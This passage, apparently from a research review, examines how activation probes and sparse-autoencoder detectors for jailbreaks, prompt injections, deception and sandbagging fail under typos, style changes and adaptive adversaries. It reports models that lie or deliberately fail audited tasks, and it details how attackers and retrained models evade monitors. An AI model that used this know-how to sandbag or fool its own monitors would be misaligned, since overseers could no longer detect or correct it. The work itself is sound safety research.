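Replacing the linear probe at the last token with a small neural network didn't help, as the network lost 12.5 points in the first test. The probe's position in the message did matter. Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few errors at the end, but when errors are everywhere, the average can't give the damaged tokens less weight.

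Some of the loss in the extreme test may reflect a change in how the monitored models handled the requests. A language model compared 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelled prompts, including prompts from the milder test. It judged that the monitored models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs but gave equivalent replies in only 76.6%. In 9% of the pairs with malicious prompts, the monitored model refused only one of the two prompts, sometimes the clean one and sometimes the misspelled one.

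David and colleagues tried two fixes for the probe at the last token. Adding misspelled examples to the training data raised its recall on texts with errors near the end from 85.4% to 93.8%. Moving the probe to a new position worked better. While processing a prompt, a language model stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The detector can start from this stored state, process a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and read the activation at the end of that text. The system then discards the extra tokens, and the model answers from the original state. With a probe trained at the new position, recall was 98.7% on misspelled texts and 99.3% on clean ones. The extra step took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

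These results come from training and test texts drawn from the same 29 datasets. When David and colleagues trained the probes on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one, the probes did much worse, even on texts without added typos. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless texts, the mean AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe. On one collection of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools, each of the five kinds of probe flagged more than 97% of the texts.

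New data sources were a much bigger problem than typos for the probe at the last token. Its recall on those seven datasets was 38.9%, and the added text raised it to 47.2%. But the added text no longer reduced the damage from typos, which lowered recall by 4.5 percentage points with it and 3.5 without it. Such small losses are hard to interpret, because a probe that already misses most malicious texts has little recall left to lose.

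### Changes of style

A change of style can harm detection even more. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied probes meant to detect when a model is lying. Such probes commonly have an AUROC above 0.96 on clean data, and Kumar's reached at least 0.998 on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main training set used 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. To test the probes, Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as formal academic prose or slang.

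| Model size | Clean AUROC | Mean AUROC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

On the largest model, the probe was no better than chance. Kumar's explanation is that the training examples were all in a neutral style, so the probe learned small stylistic differences between honest and dishonest answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes more of those differences.

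To check this, Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest one. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at about 0.93.

Varied training data explains only part of the recovery. In this second experiment, probes trained without the extra styles already had mean AUROCs of 0.916 and 0.921 on the two models, measured on the same four unseen styles. In the first experiment, the largest model's mean on those styles was 0.485. Kumar attributes this difference to reading the 34th of 62 layers instead of the 27th. If so, changing the layer raised AUROC by 0.44, and the varied training data added another 0.06. The extra styles did help on both models, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that narrow training data alone caused the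 collapse.

It is also unclear whether the improved probe detects lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe separated these examples from honest ones just as well as it separated the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the two models examined. It seems to detect the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the instruction produces. Training on more styles teaches a probe to ignore style, but the probe can still rely on the instruction to lie if every deceptive example comes with one.

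### Different kinds of lie

Kumar's probes also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on a set in which the model contradicts its own beliefs, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Using the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't solve the transfer problem.

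A natural remedy would be to train on several kinds of lie at once. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried this with logistic regression probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared five training sets: a basic set, three that each added one kind of lie (fabrications, exaggerations or omissions), and one that added all three. They tested the probes on four quite different situations, in which the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, hid what it knew about the user, gave wrong answers in a harmful context, or falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

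Moustafa and colleagues tested each training set at two depths in the model, which gave eight comparisons. The full mixture wasn't best in any of them. At the shallower depth, each of the other four training sets was best on one test. At the greater depth, adding omissions gave the best results on both tests with a harmful context, even though omissions did worse on average there than at the shallower depth. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. They used 1,000 extra examples, so if that total was the same in every condition, the mixture contained only about a third as many examples of each kind.

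The false denials produced the most extreme failure. In the main comparison, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at the shallower depth and 0.13 at the deeper one, and at the default threshold it caught at most 1% of the lies. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on half of that test set, using activations after a follow-up question about deception, and it reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the original training data had led the probe to score lies lower than honest answers. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this test but ruin others, and a developer wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse them.

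A small example shows why mixing kinds of lie is harder than mixing styles. Suppose honest answers have the activation (0, 0), fabrications (2, 0) and false denials (−1, 1). With the difference-of-means method, a probe trained only on fabrications has weights (2, 0). It gives fabrications a score of 4 and false denials a score of −2, below the honest answers' score of 0. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of lie gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and scores of 1 and 0, which raises false denials only to the same score as honest answers. Weights of (1, 2) would work for both, with scores of 2 and 1, and a better training method could find them. In a real model, a direction that works for every kind of lie may not exist, or may be too weak to stand out from other differences between the examples.

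Varied training data works best when the variation is unrelated to the label. For example, a statement's style doesn't determine whether it is a lie, so training a probe on lies and honest statements in many styles teaches it to ignore style. The same applies to length when detecting attacks. Different kinds of lie, however, may be separate things to detect, and a developer might do better with a separate probe for each. Developers also have to think of a variation before they can add it to the training data. In the typo study, adding errors to the training data recovered about 70% of the lost recall when the test used similar errors, but this is little evidence of how well the method works on other kinds of errors.

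### Attacks strengthened only against the model

Testers can make a fixed set harder by choosing attacks that work well on the monitored model. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) used such a set to compare five ways of detecting prompt injections from a model's internal state. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, together with 1,000 harmless documents in the same format. An attack counted as successful only if the model's reply visibly followed the injected instructions.

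To get more successful attacks, the researchers strengthened some that had failed. The new versions replaced 53 attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma, which brought the totals to 800 and 569 successes, respectively. The changes were guided only by whether the model followed the injected instruction, not by any detector's score, so this too was not an adaptive test of the detectors.

The table gives each detector's AUROC against the harmless documents, separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed.

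| Detector and what it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: whether an injection is present | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe: whether outside text resembles trusted instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
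| Exposure probe: whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to reject and for a detector to recognise. A subtler one may leave a weaker sign of its presence but influence the reply more, and Attention Tracker measures that influence more directly.

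The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by the number of attacks of each kind. For PIShield on Qwen it is

0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898 = 0.79

so most of the credit comes from attacks that did no harm. On Gemma, PIShield had the best overall AUROC of the five, 0.935, but both Attention Tracker and the exposure probe were better on the attacks that worked. A test that pools all attacks would have favoured the wrong detector for someone who mainly wants to prevent successful ones.

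The successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source. On Gemma, 41% of the successful attacks were strengthened versions produced by a single method, so a detector's score on them might partly reflect that method. On Qwen the share was under 7% and the detectors split the same way, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Gupta and Tembey adapted several detectors to their format and set no thresholds, so the figures don't show how many attacks each detector would miss in use.

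Making an injection more persuasive to the model can make it easier to detect if the detector measures the injection's influence on the model. An adversary who could also see the detector's scores would keep only the attacks that influenced the model without raising an alarm. The attacks in this test were not selected that way.

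## Testing against an adversary that adapts to the detector

A detector that does well on a fixed test can do much worse when the adversary can use it to design attacks. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to detect inputs that tell a customer-service assistant to abandon its instructions. The probe caught every attack in five fixed kinds of disguise. But when the adversary had full access to the model and the probe, recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 47.5%, while the model still followed the attacker's instructions.

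The results of an adaptive test also depend more on who runs it. Two teams that run the same fixed examples through a detector will get the same recall, but two teams that search for evasions may get different results because of differences in skill, time or luck. Readers can interpret the result only if the testers report what access and resources the adversary had and when the search ended.

A developer may reasonably leave out adaptive attacks if the report makes the omission clear. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors at false positive rates of 5% and 1%, and specifies that its adversary submits published jailbreaks without access to the detector and that adaptive evasion is outside its scope.

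### Choices to record

A description of the adversary's access should include what the adversary doesn't know. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method for finding behaviour that someone has secretly trained into a model. The adversary controls the model's training and knows how the method works, but doesn't know the random seed or which harmless texts the defender will use. An adversary who had those texts would be stronger than the one tested.

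The test's designer also has to choose whether the adversary develops attacks against the real detector or a stand-in. A stand-in is more realistic when the detector is private, but a failed attack is then harder to interpret, because the stand-in may have been a poor copy. A successful attack developed on a stand-in is more worrying for the developer, because the adversary needed less access. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, assumes that ordinary attackers can't see inside the model, but gives the adversary in its adaptive tests the real probes' scores.

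The adversary's budget can be a number of queries, hours of work or rounds of revision. Soopal and colleagues tested a text-based detector for sandbagging. Their models deliberately failed maths problems when the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit, and the detector looked for differences between the answers given with and without the marker. The adversary knew how the detector worked and could retrain the model after seeing the detector's results. Two rounds of retraining, each taking minutes on one machine, lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.978 to 0.560, which is much more worrying than the same fall after a year of work.

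Testers need to check that each new version of an attack still does harm. Soopal and colleagues counted an attack as working only if the marker lowered accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, and in the final version the marker still lowered it from 42.5% to 2.5%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* likewise counts an attack only if the hidden behaviour still works.

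Some papers combine harm and evasion in one number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, multiply two rates:

evasion success = (share of attempts that jailbreak the model) × (1 − recall)

The formula is exact only if the testers measure recall on the successful jailbreaks, or if detection doesn't depend on whether the jailbreak works. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts succeed and the detector flags 50 of the 100. The formula gives 40 successes without an alarm, but the true number is 50 if the detector flagged all 20 failures and 30 if it flagged none of them. Gupta and Tembey found that some detectors catch failed attacks more easily than successful ones. For those detectors, the formula would underestimate the number of successes without an alarm, so counting them directly is safer.

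Finally, the tester needs a rule for when to stop. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes one way to organise the search. One language model writes conversations that the probe might mislabel. In a blind version of this role, the model sees only a description of the probe, not earlier attempts or scores, so that part of the search isn't adaptive. A separate judge labels each conversation on its own merits, which shows whether the probe made a mistake or the attacker just changed the content. After each round, a summary records the failed and successful attempts and notes any line of attack that is exhausted.

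The tester should choose the stopping rule in advance, because a developer who can stop at any time may stop while the detector still looks good. The text-based detector of Soopal and colleagues still raised an alarm after the first round of retraining but not after the second, so a test limited to one round would have reached the opposite conclusion.

After the search ends, the tester should measure the final attack on requests that weren't used in the search. An attack chosen for its low detector scores will usually score somewhat higher on new requests, because part of its apparent success was luck. As a related check, Soopal and colleagues repeated the final training from eight new random starting points. The attack worked in seven of the eight runs, and the detector missed all seven.

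### How far detection fell

The size of the drop in recall in Wen and colleagues' test is uncertain. All of their recall figures are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have used only 40 attacks, of which the probe caught 19. With so few attacks, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 62%, which is still far below the 100% from the fixed test.

Zhang and colleagues tested other researchers' detectors as well as their own. They gave the adversary full knowledge of each detector and set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts, then tested on 500 harmless prompts and 500 adaptive jailbreaks. One of the detectors, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the activation at the last token aligns with a refusal direction. On Llama-2-7B, the published figures show that 81% of the attempts jailbroke the model and 78% both jailbroke it and evaded HiddenDetect, which implies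 a recall of about 4%. On Vicuna-7B, another open model, both figures were 90%, so recall was close to zero.

HiddenDetect may be especially easy to evade because its score is based on refusal. A successful jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, and that also tends to lower the score.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, keeps a fixed set of harmless prompts. At each layer, it finds which of them are closest to the new prompt, and it raises an alarm if the pattern across layers is unusual. It caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B. It caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate, but on a different model, Llama-2-7B, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of adaptation.

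The BASIS defence of Qin and colleagues has two linear probes that read attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. One probe estimates whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. The system blocks the input only if both probes flag it, so an adversary has to evade only one.

Qin and colleagues used two automated attack methods against each probe, with 50 attempts per combination. All attempts used Qwen3-8B, one task and one instruction template. For comparison, they ran 500 attempts with a fixed mixture of attacks.

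| Attack | Followed by the model before blocking | Share of those that BASIS blocked | Followed and not blocked, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 50 of 500 | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Method A, against the "will follow" probe | 45 of 50 | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Method B, against the "will follow" probe | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Method A, against the "injection present" probe | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
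| Method B, against the "injection present" probe | 49 of 50 | 100% | 0% |

In the worst case, the share of attempts that got through rose from 0.6% to 24.0%, a factor of 40. Most of this increase did not come from the detector. The last column is the share of attacks that the model followed, multiplied by the miss rate:

fixed mixture: 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006

worst case: 0.90 × 0.267 = 0.24

The first factor grew ninefold because the adaptive attacks were much better at controlling the model, while the miss rate grew by a factor of about 4.4. Readers need both recall and the last column, since the last column alone would greatly exaggerate the detector's decline and recall alone would not show how many attacks got through. The worst-case figure is based on only 12 unblocked attacks, so the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 37%.

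Qin and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can weaken BASIS, especially when they target the "will follow" probe, but that the complete system still provides meaningful protection. Their conclusion is fair for this model and task. None of the adaptive tests described here had human red-teamers attack a complete system with several safeguards, and none tested a detector that reads SAE features.

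### Why an untargeted detector looks sturdy

Wen and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks through a text classifier for prompt injections. Its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%, a difference of one attack if the test used 40. The classifier's final recall was higher than the probe's 47.5%.

The adversary searched for attacks that lowered the probe's score and had no reason to lower the classifier's. The result therefore shows that these attacks were specific to the probe and did not make the input look harmless in general, but it does not show that text classifiers are harder to evade. The classifier had also missed more than a third of the attacks before any attempt at evasion.

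The experiment of Soopal and colleagues gives the mirror image, since their adversary targeted the text-based detector and left the activation probe alone.

| Study | Targeted detector | Before | After | Untargeted detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Activation probe | Recall 100% | Recall 47.5% | Text classifier | Recall 62.5% | Recall 60.0% |
| Soopal and colleagues | Text-based detector | AUROC 0.978 | AUROC 0.560 | Activation probe | Trained on this version | AUROC 1.000 |

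In both studies, the detector that the adversary attacked got much worse and the other hardly changed, regardless of which kind was attacked. The studies are otherwise quite different. The adversary wrote inputs in the first and retrained the model in the second, where the probe responded to fine-tuning in general rather than to sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues warn that a probe's success in their test is little evidence of how well it would do against someone who targets activations.

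To compare two detectors fairly, a tester would have to try equally hard to evade each one in turn and measure both each time, which neither study did.

Earlier, in 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that activation-based detectors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at all levels of access. In December of that year, Bailey and colleagues showed that adversaries who target activation-based detectors can evade them. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues cautioned that probes might do relatively worse than separate classifiers under targeted attacks, partly because a probe is integrated into the model that the adversary is attacking. They had not tested Anthropic's low-compute probes against such attacks.

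In the 2026 tests, a probe that had caught every fixed disguise missed about half of the adaptive attacks, and HiddenDetect missed nearly all of them. These results rule out a stronger reading of the 2024 comparison, that activations are simply hard to manipulate. They don't settle the comparison itself, because none of the tests involved equal effort to evade both kinds of detector.

### How an adaptive test can mislead

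Testing only against a weak adversary can make a detector look more robust than it is. If Qin and colleagues had used only method B, they would have reported that BASIS blocked every successful adaptive attack. But when they used method A against the same probe on the same model, more than a quarter of the successful attacks got through.

Sometimes an attack is too weak even to control the model. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues tried to strengthen their attacks with an automated method, but the model followed only 10% of the modified attacks, compared with 28% of the originals. They explicitly declined to treat this as evidence of robustness to a stronger version of the attack. Reporting only the drop in successful attacks could have made the same experiment look like a good result.

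Counting an attack that no longer causes harm as an evasion makes the detector look worse than it is. In one of the eight repeated trainings by Soopal and colleagues, the marker lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The text-based detector raised no alarm, but there was hardly any sandbagging to detect, so it would have been wrong to count this as an evasion.

The researchers found a subtler version of the problem in eight other models. Each model had clearly sandbagged when they checked it with one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but not with the system prompt used to test the detectors. A detector that raised no alarm under the second prompt could therefore have been correct. Testers need to confirm the harm under exactly the same conditions in which the detector produces its score.

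A detector that raises an alarm on everything will pass any adaptive test. Qin and colleagues compared BASIS with known-answer detection, which adds a secret key to the prompt and checks whether the model still reproduces it. On Qwen3-8B this method had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, yet no successful attack got through. Its F1 score was 0.667, which is what a detector gets by flagging every input in a test that is half harmful: precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and

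F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

A result from an adaptive test needs to include the detector's false positive rate at the same threshold. Ordinary harmless inputs may not be enough to measure that rate. If the search produces attacks with unusual wording or formatting, the detector may be responding to those features rather than to harmful content. Testers can check this by giving harmless requests the same wording or formatting.

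The adaptive tests of the layer-24 probe and of BASIS each used only one model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively, so their results may not hold for other models.

The results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) no longer stand. The paper reported that a probe reading activations while the model writes the first few tokens of its reply caught 65% of detector-aware attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Mistral-7B. Mitra argued that the probe had learned the typical wording of one family of attacks rather than harm itself. On Llama it read the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect the words, so it could catch only variants that kept the familiar wording.

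In November 2026 Mitra added a note to the paper that its empirical results are not supported because of errors in the evaluation code. Neither figure is therefore evidence about either model, and there is no reliable result to explain until someone repeats the experiment correctly. The rest of the paper is unchanged and the 65% is still in the abstract, so a reader who searches for the number could easily miss the correction.

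### What a failed attack establishes

One verified evasion is enough to prove that the detector can be evaded under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack proves only that one adversary, with a given method and budget, did not evade that version of the detector.

Method B made the model follow the injected instruction in all 50 attempts against the "will follow" probe, and BASIS blocked all 50. At 95% confidence, the miss rate for further attacks of this kind is below about 6%. This limit doesn't apply to other methods, since Method A's miss rate against the same probe was 27%.

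An adversary with more information should do at least as well as one with less, because they can ignore the extra information. Yet BASIS did better in three of the four adaptive conditions than it had against the fixed mixture of attacks. It blocked all 149 successful attacks in those three conditions, but missed 3 of the 50 in the mixture. If all 199 attacks had been equally likely to get through, the chance of all three misses falling in the mixture would be only about 1.5%. The adaptive attacks in these three conditions were therefore probably easier to detect than those in the mixture, so they show very little about how BASIS would cope with a competent adversary who had the same access.

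A tester can also check whether an attack method works by running it against a detector with known weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' comparison partly does this. Their adaptive attacks brought HiddenDetect's recall close to zero, so their failure to do the same to MTK can't simply be due to a general inability to design such attacks. But they tailored a separate attack to each detector, and the one for MTK may have been less well designed.

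MTK's design makes its result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe it as hard to optimise against directly. It uses the ranking of a prompt's neighbours, which can stay the same while the activation changes and then switch suddenly. Such a score may give an automated search little guidance, so the search may fail even if many inputs would evade the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is named for this kind of problem. A detector that is hard to optimise against still gives some protection because evading it takes more effort, but that protection could disappear when somebody finds a better search method.

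A report should give the detector's recall after each round of the search, as Soopal and colleagues did with AUROC, so that readers can see whether a larger budget would probably have changed the outcome. If recall was still falling when the budget ran out, the test ended too early to show where it would have settled. A failure to evade the detector is more informative when several different methods stopped making progress long before the end.

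## Sparse features, neurons and rules compared with raw activations

A linear probe on raw activations can use any direction that separates its training examples, including one that reflects sentence form or formatting. A classifier limited to a handful of SAE features has less freedom, and people can read the features' labels and remove any unrelated to harm. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether using SAE features makes a detector more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. They had expected that harmful intent would be a fairly simple combination of concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would capture each concept in one or a few features.

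Detectors that read sparse features may be easier to evade than those that read raw activations, because an SAE describes each activation with a few active features and discards whatever they don't capture. Many SAEs also switch features on and off abruptly, so a small change in the text can make a feature disappear.

### How a feature can vanish

A top-k SAE computes a preliminary value for every feature, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a detector raises an alarm when the "explosives" feature is above 1. Someone then makes a small edit to the text:

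| Feature | Preliminary value before | Output before | Preliminary value after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Explosives | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Politeness | 3.0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The edit raised politeness by 0.2 and left explosives unchanged, but politeness has replaced explosives in the top two, so the alarm disappears. A linear probe with the explosives feature's encoder weights would output 3.1 before and after the edit. A tester who used the distance formula for probes here would conclude that the explosives value has to fall by 2.1 to suppress the alarm, when it doesn't have to fall at all.

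Some SAEs avoid this competition by giving each feature its own cutoff. A feature above its cutoff keeps its full value, and one below it becomes zero. With a cutoff of 3, a preliminary value of 3.1 stays 3.1 and a value of 2.9 becomes 0. Other features no longer affect whether a feature is kept, but its value still jumps suddenly at the cutoff.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE for GPT-4o to keep 64 of about 512,000 features per token. They then replaced the top-k rule with a shared cutoff that left 64 features active on average. They trained classifiers on the resulting feature values and also on the preliminary values, before any had been set to zero. When the classifiers used each feature's maximum over the text, both kinds performed about equally well. The information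 lost by setting features to zero therefore mattered little on ordinary test data, but the comparison didn't include an adversary.

### Changing one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measure how far an adversary can change SAE features with a very small edit. They call an SAE robust if similar texts activate similar features and unrelated texts activate different ones. They measure the difference between two texts by how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. This assumes that small edits change the meaning only slightly, which isn't always true.

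To compare two sets of features, they take the k most active features for each text and compute

overlap = (number of features in both sets) / k

In the top-k example, the overlap between the original and edited text is 1/2, although no preliminary value changed by more than 0.2. Small changes in these values can therefore cause a large fall in overlap.

The experiments used five SAEs on three open models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Four text collections paired harmful requests with harmless prompts, business news with sports news, positive with negative film reviews, and texts about art with texts about science. For each combination of SAE and collection, the researchers chose 200 pairs with little initial feature overlap, usually less than 30%. The adversary had full access to the model and could replace or add one token. Most texts were 5 to 30 tokens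 long, so one token made up a larger share than it would in a typical conversation.

The main results are for the larger Gemma model and harmful requests, and the other combinations followed similar trends. An adversary trying to change the features as much as possible reduced the overlap with the original set to roughly 20–30%. When the adversary instead tried to imitate the features of the unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

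The adversary also tried to switch individual features on or off. This worked for over 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. The only attempts that consistently failed were those to switch on the features that were least active on a text. Li and colleagues think that many of those features never become active on any text, so this failure offers little reassurance about the features a detector would use.

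All these figures are averages over attempts at every position in the text. An adversary would keep only the best attempt, so the averages probably understate the risk for short texts. The researchers also had limited computing power and expect that a longer search would find stronger attacks.

For a safety detector, the 90% figure is more worrying than the fall in overlap, because a detector that reads one feature fails when that feature switches off. A classifier over hundreds of features may lose only part of its score. However, the selected features weren't necessarily related to harm. Separately, the researchers chose several features with clear, consistent labels and found texts that strongly activated them. They could switch these features off too, but they report only examples, not a success rate.

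### Probes on the same texts

Li and colleagues tested whether the edits had changed how the model represented the text's meaning. For each collection, they trained a linear probe on the raw activations to detect one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. They then compared each probe's miss rate on the original texts with its miss rate on 600 edited ones.

| Monitored model | Harmful requests | Business news | Positive reviews | Art and humanities |
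|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | +2.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. The edits raised the probe's miss rate by at most 4.5 points, so the probe could still detect the broad property even though the edits had replaced most of the active features.

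The adversary was targeting the SAE features, so this doesn't prove that probes are harder to evade. Untargeted detectors also hardly changed in the tests by Wen and colleagues and by Soopal and colleagues.

The probe results also measure errors in a yes-or-no decision, while the SAE results measure changes in individual features or in the whole set. A classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from many SAE features might have withstood the same edits nearly as well as the probe.

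### Replacing a word with a synonym

Features might also change whenever someone rewords a text, even without an adversary. As a control, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Average overlap with the original features was between 66% and 73%, depending on the SAE, so nearly a third of the set changed even though the meaning should have stayed almost the same.

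But replacing words with synonyms didn't switch any of the selected features on or off. For the switch-off test, the researchers used the five most active features on each text, which are probably further from switching off than the weaker ones. Ordinary rewording seems to affect mostly the weaker features, while switching off a strong one takes a deliberate search. A developer who tests a feature-based detector only with paraphrases could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would withstand an adversary.

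Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing to remove noise. Their attacks could help developers identify unstable features and leave them out of a detector.

### Do readable features avoid accidental cues?

Smith and colleagues trained detectors for harmful intent on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and included four known jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources and used two different jailbreaks. They also added instructions that turned harmful text into a harmless request, for example by asking only for synonyms of its words.

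The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, though it came close in some cases. Classifiers with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did somewhat worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a classifier limited to a few meaningful features to be less affected by the change in data.

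Readable features did help the team find a problem in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because the harmless collection contained questions while all the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the detectors. The raw-activation probe also benefited from that cleaning, so the final comparison understates how useful the SAE was.

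A developer can also find such cues without an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it scored highest and found punctuation again. SAE labels make this inspection more convenient because somebody has already done part of the work.

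Readable features can help a developer find a misleading cue, but they don't stop a classifier from using it, and an adversary who can inspect the features can find the cue too. In their 2024 work on requests about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues noticed a feature that predicted harmlessness in their synthetic training data for reasons unrelated to harm. When they added text with this cue to 300 harmful prompts, the feature-based classifier and the raw-activation classifier both rated nearly all of them harmless, because both had learned the cue from the same data. A cue that they found by inspecting raw activations was far less effective against either classifier.

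Accidental cues may not be the main reason feature-based classifiers fail on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. In two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature improved AUROC on shifted data, but by just 0.02 and 0.05. One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". Its best feature had an obviously relevant label, but the feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. Its label was accurate for English text but wrongly implied that the feature was independent of language.

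Replying to the Google DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that they are not a good test of SAEs. He wrote that even a perfect SAE might not make a classifier with a few features generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He would rather test whether people can improve a detector by choosing which features it may use. The small gains from removing irrelevant features give his idea some support, but that experiment covered only three tasks and used a language model rather than people to choose the features.

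### Why the comparisons disagree

Some studies found that SAE features do better than raw activations on shifted data, and others found that they do worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the classifiers combine tokens, which baselines the researchers used and what text the SAE was trained on.

Taking the maximum of each SAE feature over all tokens makes sense because it measures how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the text. The entries of a raw activation have no separate meanings, so taking the maximum of each entry makes much less sense. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a probe has weights (1, 1). Each token scores 1. Taking the maximum of each entry gives (2, 2), which scores 4 even though neither token had that activation. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum helped with SAE features but made raw-activation probes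 worse.

With this method, SAE features detected harassment, violence and false answers better than a probe on the last token's raw activations, as long as the training and test data came from the same source. But a classifier that reads the whole text has an advantage over one that reads a single token, whatever its inputs are. Kantamneni and colleagues measured this effect by counting how often an SAE classifier was the best choice for a dataset. It was best on 2.2% of datasets when every classifier read only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE classifier could take the maximum over the text. The share fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes on raw activations, which also read the whole text.

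The benefit of reading the whole text also depends on the property being detected. Smith and colleagues gained little from taking the maximum across the text, possibly because the model had already gathered the information about harm at the end of the user's message. With few training examples, Tillman and Mossing's SAE classifier was better at judging whether film reviews were positive when it used only the last token.

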